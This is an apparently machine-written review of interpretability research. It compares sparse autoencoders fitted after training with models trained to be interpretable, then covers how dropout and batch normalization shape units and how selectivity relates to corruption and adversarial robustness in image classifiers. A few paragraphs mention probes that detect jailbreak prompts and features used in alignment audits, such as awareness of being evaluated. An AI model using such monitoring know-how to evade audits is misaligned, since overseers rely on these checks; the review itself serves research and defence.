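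How hard it is to preserve performance also depends on the method. A SoLU model has to predict all kinds of text with its modified layers, so matching the loss of an ordinary model is a demanding standard, and the model may have met it by representing some concepts in ways that are hard to see in individual units. MonoLoss changed one layer of a network that already worked, which put much less performance at risk.

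Only Koh and colleagues tested whether accuracy held up when the inputs changed, and theirs is the method whose units received human labels. Removing toxic experts from Monet changes what the model writes, but Park and colleagues did not test whether noisy or adversarial prompts could bring the toxic text back. A first robustness test of the other methods would require little new training. Park and colleagues have released Monet's trained models, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 from the MonoLoss experiments could be tested on the corrupted and adversarial images that researchers already use for ordinary classifiers.

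## The case for leaving training alone and interpreting afterwards

Selectivity rewards, SoLU and concept bottlenecks all change the deployed network, so any loss of performance affects its users. Other researchers would train the network in whatever way performs best and then look for concepts in the finished model. Their premise is the superposition hypothesis, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) offers as one explanation for polysemantic neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a polysemantic neuron is the wrong unit to examine, and training doesn't need to correct it.

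If concepts are directions spread over several neurons, a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards can find them. The original model is unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy, robustness and speed. The method also works on existing models, and researchers can replace a poor autoencoder without retraining the model.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a one-layer language model with 512 hidden neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. Setting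 the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the feature.

One of the researchers then scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the feature or neuron represented. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The examples covered weak as well as strong activity, so this test avoids the main weakness of the SoLU test.

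### Why Anthropic turned away from architecture

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition. They expected such models to perform much worse but still be useful for research. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

Training can favor a polysemantic neuron, which fires for several features, over one that fires for a single feature. Suppose, for example, that a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only for A, the model is right whenever A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average cross-entropy is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always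 has to guess between two tokens, and its cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favors the second neuron because its loss is lower.

| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error over the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A yes-or-no signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, whatever it stands for. If A were present in half of all texts and the other three in a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would be better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.55 against 0.61 for a neuron for A and B together. But most concepts in language are far rarer than that, so the pressure towards polysemantic neurons should be common. When all four concepts are equally common, squared error is the same for both kinds of neuron. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues expected them to produce cleaner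 features than a language model does.

The example assumes that neurons are scarce. With four neurons, the model could represent each feature with its own neuron and make no errors. Bricken and colleagues also give no measurements for their one-neuron-at-a-time models, and they conclude only that architecture cannot make language models *fully* monosemantic.

Training still seems able to reduce polysemanticity partially. The blog essay *Training for Interpretability* describes a 30-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, in which only the most active 10% of neurons in each layer could fire. A measure of polysemanticity fell by about 30%, while perplexity rose from 19.8 to 20.5. The author also judged 20 neurons from each model by hand and found nine monosemantic neurons in the sparse model and five in the ordinary one, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

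### An exchange about regularization

The same disagreement came up in a discussion of the first report of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to elicit the knowledge in AI models. A commenter strongly suspected that dropout and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, make models much less interpretable by favoring solutions that spread each concept over several neurons.

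The researchers answered that they were open to changing how a model is trained but "very scared" of changing its regularization, since in the worst case this could greatly affect performance. Highly polysemantic neurons might work better, in which case an interpretation method would have to handle them. The researchers were more interested in disentangling such neurons than in discouraging them. The commenter replied that a different penalty, combined with noise in the weight updates, could replace the benefits of dropout.

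Neither side offered measurements of interpretability. The authors' research method requires a proposal to work even in the worst case, so their answer is a reason for caution, not a prediction that performance would fall.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The original model loses nothing only as long as the dictionary stays outside it. To see how much of the model a dictionary captures, researchers replace a layer's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the result as a proxy for the original model. A common score compares the proxy's loss with the loss after setting the layer's activity to zero:

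share recovered = (L_zero − L_proxy) / (L_zero − L_original).

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of a layer's reduction in loss is kept when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activity. The score was 79% for the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely and 94.5% for one with 131,072 features. In larger models the score can be misleading, because removing a layer's activity raises the loss so much. If the loss is 2.0 with the original activity, 12.0 without it and 2.2 with the reconstruction, the score is 98%, although an increase of 0.2 could undo a large part of a model's training.

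*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in GPT-4. Its autoencoder had 16 million features and scored 98.2%, but inserting the autoencoder's output into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Using this modified model in place of GPT-4 would impose a far larger alignment tax than SoLU or Monet does. GPT-4 can still run unmodified, but an auditor who reads only the features will miss whatever distinguishes it from a much weaker model.

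A larger dictionary reduces the error only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, with a term that does not shrink as features are added. The formula gives a minimum error of about 20% of the variation in the layer's activity with 32 features active at a time, and about 18% with 128. This remaining error could be noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

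The remainder also complicates experiments. If a researcher switches off a feature and passes on the edited reconstruction, the output changes partly because the remainder is gone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding only the change to the original activity:

v′ = v + D(f′ − f),

where f and f′ are the feature activities before and after the edit, and D converts features back into the layer's activity. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the remainder still passes through the model unexamined.

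### The compute for a dictionary

Training a single autoencoder can take little compute. Each one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Covering a whole model takes much more. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 language models and some layers of a third. According to Google DeepMind (2024), training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, plus storage for about 20 pebibytes of model activity. The developer does this work once and can share the result. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released a second set for the whole Gemma 3 family, which goes up to 27 billion parameters.

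### Whether the features help in practice

A dictionary can reconstruct activity well without finding the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work because the concept that matters may be rare.

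The researchers then tested language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The restricted versions scored about as well: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. However, the restriction still allowed a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these scores establish little than that the features are random.

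Simpler methods often do better than autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark that tests methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from differences in average activity scored 84.5, while the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two interventions acted on different layers, so the use of autoencoder features may not explain the whole gap.

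Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result in March 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts. Plain linear probes were almost perfect, even on new types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while probes on a few autoencoder features did clearly worse. Probes on the full reconstruction also did worse, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority. Better reconstruction may not solve the problem, since Kantamneni and colleagues warn in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction quality is not necessarily a good guide to performance on practical tasks.

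These results count against autoencoders more than against interpretation after training, because linear probes also leave the model unchanged. But a probe finds only the concept that someone has chosen to look for, so autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Anthropic tried using autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Der, Kamath and Thompson, also at Anthropic, describe in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* starting from conversations in which a model behaved worryingly and looking for important active features, such as one for distress or for awareness of being evaluated.

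### The reply from the training side

Those who prefer to train for interpretability object that a method applied afterwards can miss or mislabel the concepts a model uses. It can miss a concept through feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs where both apply. For example, a feature for French might not activate on a French legal phrase because a feature for legal French activates instead. An auditor checking only the French feature would wrongly conclude that the text was not French.

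Even a successful intervention can be misleading about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result in which editing a direction changed a model's answer as intended, but by a route the model did not ordinarily use. One part of the direction tracked the concept but did not affect the output, and the other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit moved the signal from the first part to the second.

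Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such failures are to be expected because ordinary training rewards prediction and does not reward having parts that people can understand. They work at Guide Labs, which trains its own model, Steerling-8B, to have those parts. Just before the model's output, a concept bottleneck makes the score for each possible next token the sum of the named concepts' contributions and a remainder. If "sports" adds 1.5 to a token's score, removing that concept lowers the score by exactly 1.5.

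Madsen and colleagues found that the bottleneck reduced performance by the same small amount across training runs covering a thousandfold range of compute. Steerling-8B also came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. The training runs are better evidence because they compare models with and without the bottleneck, while the open models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design.

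Building concepts into a model does not remove the problems of coverage and naming. Steerling-8B still has an unexplained remainder, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the layers before the bottleneck are understandable. They also warn that, as in earlier bottlenecks, a concept can carry information that its name leaves out.

### Equal compute and equal faithfulness

The two approaches use compute at different stages, so a fair test would give both the same total compute. If a dictionary takes 15% of that compute, the ordinary model should train on the other 85%. The interpretable model's total should also include its extra work, which for Steerling-8B includes labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts.

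The explanations would also have to be equally faithful. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model in a way that training prepared it for. Researchers using either approach could name the concepts behind an output, predict the effect of removing each one, and report how much of the output they cannot explain. They could enlarge the dictionary or strengthen the training constraint until both explanations were equally faithful, and then compare the models' accuracy and robustness.

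If an ordinary model with a dictionary fitted afterwards still outperformed a model trained for interpretability, there would be little reason to change training. Training for interpretability would be the better choice if the dictionary had to grow so large that the ordinary model did worse. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. It would have to cover several model sizes, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries for the same reconstruction error, while Madsen and colleagues report a penalty that stays fixed.

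## What dropout and batch normalization do to units

Developers adopted dropout and batch normalization to make networks train better, but both also change what individual units represent. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. This favours spreading a concept over several units, as the commenter on the Alignment Research Center's report suspected, but spreading a concept does not necessarily make any of those units harder to interpret.

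### Why dropout favours spreading

With a dropout rate of p, each unit has a probability p of outputting zero at any training step. The network divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same. After training, every unit is active.

Suppose that the next layer reads a signal of strength a from one unit. During training it receives a/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. The average is a, and the variance is

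a²/(1 − p) − a² = a²p/(1 − p).

If n units carry a/n each, their variances add up to

n × (a/n)² × p/(1 − p) = a²p/(n(1 − p)),

which is n times smaller. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the variance falls from a² to 0.1a², and the chance of losing the whole signal falls from one in two to about one in a thousand. Noise of this kind usually raises the training loss, so training tends to spread the signal.

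In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) derived the effect of dropout exactly for linear regression. On average, dropout on the inputs adds a penalty on squared weights, similar to weight decay. The penalty for using one input with a weight of 1 is therefore ten times the penalty for using ten identical inputs with weights of 0.1, because 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

The ten units could all be copies of one dog detector. Each copy would be as interpretable as the original, but the layer would have nine fewer units for other concepts. Alternatively, each unit could respond to a different mixture of dogs, trucks and lamps, which would save capacity but make all ten polysemantic.

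A small example shows when mixing pays off. Concept A, at strength a, adds a to both of two units. Concept B, at strength b, adds b to one unit and subtracts it from the other. Leaving out the activation function, the average of the two units gives A, and half their difference gives B. Under dropout, the variance of the reading for A is (a² + b²)/2 × p/(1 − p). The table gives this variance as a multiple of a²p/(1 − p), the value for a single dedicated unit:

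| Arrangement | Units needed for A and B | B absent | B as strong as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies per concept | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two mixed units | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Mixing halves the noise without extra units, as long as A and B rarely occur together. If B is present and stronger than A, mixing is worse than using a dedicated unit.

Srivastava and colleagues also thought that copying was a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is an inefficient way to send it over a noisy line. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) developed this comparison in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. With dropout rate D, a code without redundancy loses a fraction D of its information at every layer, while a good error-correcting code loses that fraction of its capacity only once. After five layers at a rate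 of 20%, the code without redundancy keeps 33% of its capacity and the error-correcting code keeps 80%. Marshall and Kirchner expect this redundancy to discourage monosemantic neurons.

Their experiments support the claim about redundancy but not the conclusion about neurons. They trained an image autoencoder at several dropout rates and found that higher rates concentrated a layer's activity in fewer directions. Rotating a layer does not change this measure, so the measure cannot distinguish copies of a clear unit from mixtures.

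### Cleaner features in one autoencoder

Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to make individual units more useful, because a unit that can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes has to learn something that works in many contexts. They trained two autoencoders with 256 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used 50% dropout in one of them. Both reconstructed test images about equally well. In pictures of the learned weights, the units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while the units trained without it showed no meaningful pattern on their own.

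Dropout also made activity sparser. Unit activities formed a sharp peak at zero, and their average fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. The lower average alone would not show sparsity, since it could be a change of scale that the next layer offsets with larger weights.

This is weak evidence for interpretable units in general, because the researchers judged the features by eye and the images contained little besides strokes. In the same paper, dropout also made activity sparser in a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of network, but the features became coarser than the sharp strokes that ordinary training produced.

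### Counting concept detectors

Network Dissection replaced such visual judgments with a count of the different concepts that each layer's units detected. The labelled concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the image positions where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They divided the area that these positions shared with a concept by the total area that either covered. If the result was above 0.04, the unit counted as a detector of that concept.

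The threshold is loose. If a unit's active area and the concept's area are equal, an overlap of 8% is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels of units that earlier raters had found interpretable. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

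Rotating this layer at random removed most of its detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether later layers could learn from rotated units. They froze the network up to the rotation and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the later layers learned almost equally well from both.

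Bau and colleagues used the same count to study dropout. Their standard AlexNet applied dropout only in the fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, and classified scenes with 50.0% accuracy. Without dropout, accuracy fell to 49.2%, and the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. This suggests that dropout helped object detectors form.

Dropout had a very different effect when applied to the convolutional layer itself. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off half of that layer's units at each training step. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, and the number of interpretable units fell sharply. This suggests mixing, because that number should not have fallen if dropout had only produced copies of clear detectors.

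The two experiments are compatible because dropout directly pushes the convolutional layer to spread its concepts across units only when it is applied to that layer, not to later ones. Dropout in the convolutional layer may also shift specialization to other layers. When it was applied to the last convolutional layer, deleting single units from the layer before it hurt performance on particular classes more than in the standard network. Each comparison used one image network that is small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated either comparison in a large modern network.

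### What happens when units are deleted

Dropout trains a network to work with some of its units missing, so deleting units after training tests how well it learned to do so. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorized random labels. They set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training data. The networks that had memorized labels lost accuracy faster on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among 200 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images were also more robust to deletion than the five that did worst.

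Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on correct labels were similarly robust at all three rates. The researchers explain that a memorizing network needs only enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in training. They did not look for these copies, but the rapid loss of accuracy beyond the training rate fits the explanation. Dropout's protection against losing units therefore seems to end near the training rate, and any robustness beyond that comes from what the network has learned.

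Morcos and colleagues also found that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to overall performance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from deleting a unit was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. They suspected that selective units might even be harmful, and Leavitt and Morcos later tested this by training networks to have more or less selective units.

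Zhou and colleagues showed that deleting a selective unit can barely change overall accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on a few classes. Deleting a unit that detected beds lowered AlexNet's accuracy over 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop, or 38 of about 73 points summed over all classes. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

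For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with randomly rotated directions. Removing these caused smaller losses on single classes. Removing highly selective units tended to cause the largest losses. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units were important to most classes, others to particular classes, and some to none.

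An auditor who wants to know how a network recognizes bedrooms therefore has good reason to study the bed unit, even though overall accuracy barely depends on it. This is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos, because a network can depend on its existing selective units and still do worse when training pushes every unit to be selective.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts a unit's average over the current batch of training examples, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably.

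Morcos and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Networks with batch normalization withstood the deletion of units much better. Their units were less class-selective, but each unit's activity carried more information about an image's class. Units that detect concepts shared by several classes, such as fur, would also produce this result, so the result alone does not show that the units were harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues' count avoids this problem because it includes concepts that are not classes.

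Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, but they offer this as an intuition and did not test it. Standard batch normalization rescales each unit separately and does not itself rotate the axes. Another possible reason is that it centres each unit's input, so without a learned shift, a ReLU unit is active on roughly half of its inputs. A detector for a rare concept needs to be inactive much more often, which negative biases made possible in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. A network can learn such a shift during training, so this explanation is also only a hypothesis.

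Batch normalization does not prevent interpretable units from forming. Of the architectures that Bau and colleagues compared, ResNet, which uses batch normalization throughout, had the largest number of distinct detectors. However, ResNet also has many more units in its last convolutional layer, and VGG did best relative to its number of units in the extended study. Language models usually normalize across the units of a layer instead of across a batch, so these findings may not apply to them.

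### Fewer features in toy networks

More recent work asks whether dropout reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. They then computed the number of effective features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

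Bereska and colleagues tested small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell by up to half, with the largest losses in narrow networks. They propose that redundancy uses up capacity, so the network drops its less important features. Superposition would then fall even if each remaining feature covered more neurons and made those neurons more polysemantic.

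Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. The blog post *superposition and dropout* similarly found that dropout generally reduced superposition in toy models, except when features differed in importance and were often active. But reducing superposition does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, since neurons can be polysemantic without it.

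Dropout's effect on interpretability depends on the layer, the network and the spare capacity, so dropout should not be classed as generally helping or harming it. No experiment has directly compared how often dropout produces copies and how often it produces mixtures. Zhou and colleagues' result is still a good reason to avoid strong dropout in a layer where someone wants interpretable units.

### Dropout in current language models

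Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining, so the question rarely arises at that stage. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, describe how dropout rates fell from 50% in 2012 to 10% in BERT and GPT-2, while reports on newer open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it gains little from dropout.

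Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also reduced performance.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method, MEND, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, and that an editing method has to change all of them. This explanation fits the variance calculation, but they did not examine neurons or locate the copies.

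The case against dropout is weaker when a model trains on the same data more than once. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that dropout was already known to help then. Repeating data has since become common as high-quality text runs short, according to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025). That paper proposes dropping tokens, while *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varies how each text is presented to the model. Neither approach switches off hidden units, so neither pushes the model as directly as dropout does to spread a concept over several neurons.

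## Resistance to corruption and resistance to attack

Whether interpretable units make a model more robust depends on whether it faces corruption or attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. Leavitt and Morcos tested both corruption and attack in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020, revised 2021), using the same regularizer as in their work on clean accuracy. They found that lower selectivity helped against corruption, while higher selectivity helped against attack.

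### Corrupted images

The corrupted images came from Tiny ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C, which are altered copies of the ordinary test sets. The alterations include noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at several strengths. The networks had not trained on these corruptions.

An ordinary ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Penalizing selectivity at α = −2 raised this to 17% and improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption. The penalty also helped ResNet50, a deeper network, on 14 of the 15 types, and ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 types in CIFAR10-C. Rewarding selectivity made the networks more vulnerable to corruption.

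The penalty also improved ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, but that explains little of the 3.5-point gain on corrupted images. At α = −1, clean accuracy rose by only about 4% in relative terms. If corrupted accuracy had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 13.5% to about 14.0%. The improvement is modest in practice, since the network still misclassified five out of six corrupted images.

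The results for rewarding selectivity are harder to interpret because doing so also lowered clean accuracy. A network that has learned less about clean photographs will usually recognize fewer foggy ones too. The evidence that lower selectivity improves robustness to corruption is therefore stronger than the evidence that higher selectivity reduces it.

### Attacked images

Leavitt and Morcos used two attacks that follow the network's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

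Networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy under these attacks. The paper's abstract and figure caption both give this result, but one sentence in its results section mistakenly states the reverse.

Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. Any protection from selective units therefore seems to apply only to images altered using gradients. But accuracy on ImageNet-A is usually so low that a small effect would be hard to detect.

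Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks for robustness and then measured their selectivity. Selectivity fell with AugMix, a method meant to help against corruption by training on blends of randomly altered copies of each image. It rose with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that PGD has altered. Both results fit the pattern, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments with the regularizer, because AugMix and adversarial training change much else about a network.

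### Why attack and corruption differ

Leavitt and Morcos looked for an explanation in how easily a change to the image spreads through the network. They began with the input–output Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each pixel value changes slightly. If J is the Jacobian, x the image and δ a small change to it, then

y(x + δ) ≈ y(x) + Jδ.

The Jacobian was smaller in more selective networks, so a small change to the image moved their outputs less.

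Sensitivity of this kind matters much more for an attack than for random noise. Suppose one output responds to each of d pixel values with the same strength g. Independent noise of typical size ε partly cancels out, so it moves the output by about εg√d. An attacker who can change each value by ε pushes them all in the harmful direction and moves the output by εgd. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 pixels in three colour channels, or 12,288 values, so the attack moves the output about 111 times as far as noise of the same size.

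However, a smaller Jacobian should also reduce the effect of weak noise, so it can't explain why selective networks did worse on corrupted images. The approximation above may be poor for fog and blur, which are large, structured changes.

Leavitt and Morcos then measured how sensitive each hidden unit is to changes in the image. In selective networks, this sensitivity varied more from unit to unit and from image to image. In less selective networks, it was more consistent, so an attacker can disturb more units at once. They describe this as a larger attack surface.

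A simplified example shows how this could matter for attacks without affecting noise. Suppose that four units each depend on different pixels and the next layer adds up their outputs. A change of a given size moves each unit by its sensitivity:

| Sensitivity of the four units | Typical effect of random changes | Largest effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
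| 2, 0, 0, 0 | √4 = 2 | 2 |

Random changes affect both networks equally, but the attack is twice as effective on the one whose units are equally sensitive. Steunou (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, similarly reports that sparser projections make attacks less effective. Sparsity differs from class selectivity, so this result supports the general idea but not the specific claim about selective units.

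The dropout calculation suggests why low selectivity would help against corruption, which the example does not show. If ten units share the signal for a class, independent disturbances to those units partly cancel, whereas a disturbance to a single class-selective unit does not. An attacker can push all ten units in the same direction, so sharing the signal protects much less against attack. This is a plausible account of why the two forms of robustness diverge, but it assumes that corruption disturbs the units independently, and fog may well shift many of them together.

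### Dimensionality in the early layers

The last part of the explanation is dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies from image to image. If a layer's activity depended only on which of ten classes an image belonged to, it could take only ten values and vary in at most nine dimensions. The activity of a layer that also represents colour, position and texture can vary in many more.

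Leavitt and Morcos found that the early layers of less selective networks had higher dimensionality. Attacked images also increased the dimensionality of early layers more than corrupted images did. They connect the two findings by proposing that an attack spreads into more directions than a corruption does, and that a less selective network has more directions available to the attack.

Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, offers indirect support. Godfrey restricted a PGD attack to a subset V of the dimensions of the input space X and found that its success increased with

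ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ε is the budget, and p is the norm used to measure the change. When the budget limits each pixel separately, p is infinite and q is 1. An attacker restricted to half the dimensions then needs twice the budget for the same success. When the budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, p and q are both 2, and the attacker needs only about 1.4 times the budget.

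Godfrey's dimensions are input dimensions, which an attacker controls directly. Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensionality of hidden layers, and all the networks they compared received images with the same number of pixels. An attacker who alters the image may be unable to change a layer's activations along some directions, and changes along others may not affect the network's answer. The regularizer also changed selectivity and dimensionality together, so a direct test would change the dimensionality of the early layers while holding selectivity constant.

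### The strength of the attack

The claim that selective networks resist attack depends on how hard the attacker tried. Leavitt and Morcos gave PGD a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063 per pixel, and a step size of 0.0001. Even if every step moves a pixel in the same direction, using the whole budget takes

0.0627 / 0.0001 ≈ 628 steps.

The paper's text gives the number of steps only for the dimensionality analysis, which used 40. In 40 steps a pixel can change by at most 0.004 (about 1/255), or 6% of the budget. The dimensionality results therefore describe very small attacks, as do any accuracies in the paper's curves measured after a similar number of steps. Godfrey also found that PGD did not reach the edge of its budget with some standard step sizes, and treated reaching it as essential.

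A network with a small Jacobian resists tiny changes to an image, but it may not resist larger ones, because its outputs may change much faster a little further from the original. Networks without adversarial training usually lose almost all their accuracy to a well-run PGD attack with half the budget that Leavitt and Morcos set. With enough attack steps, their selective and less selective networks might all have fallen to nearly zero accuracy.

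The fast gradient sign method does use its whole budget, since it makes the full change in one step. But it relies on the gradient at the original image, which may no longer point in a harmful direction after such a large change. A network can therefore withstand this method and still fail against an attack that takes many small steps. The agreement between the two attacks is less reassuring because neither was strong.

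Gradient masking can make a network seem robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to images that would fool it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with a transfer test, in which one network classifies images altered to fool another. Since the attack uses the other network's gradients, uninformative gradients in the tested network can't block it. After this test, Leavitt and Morcos still concluded that selectivity protects against gradient-based attacks.

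A transfer test is better at revealing masking than at ruling it out. If images made for another network do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack has missed something. But the network isn't necessarily robust if they do little damage, because the images may exploit weaknesses it does not share. Networks with very different selectivity have different representations, so poor transfer between them would be unsurprising. Images altered by only 1/255 are also weak attacks on any network, which further limits the test.

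More convincing tests would run PGD until the loss stops rising, repeat it from several random starting points, and add an attack that doesn't use gradients. Researchers have often broken apparently robust defences with better attacks. The experiments support the narrower claim that selective networks resist weak gradient attacks better than less selective ones.

### The disagreement about noise

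The difference between corruption and attack does not resolve the conflict with Zhang and colleagues, because they also tested noisy and corrupted images and found the opposite effect. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Leavitt and Morcos | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units changed | All hidden layers | Final features |
| Training | With class labels | Contrastive, without labels, followed by a linear probe |
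| Measure | Class selectivity index | Share of a feature's activating images from its most common class |
| Test images | 15 or 19 types of corruption | Gaussian and uniform noise, sketches, stylized images, common corruptions |
| Effect of more specialized units | Lower accuracy on corrupted images | 0.8 to 1.9 points higher on common corruptions |

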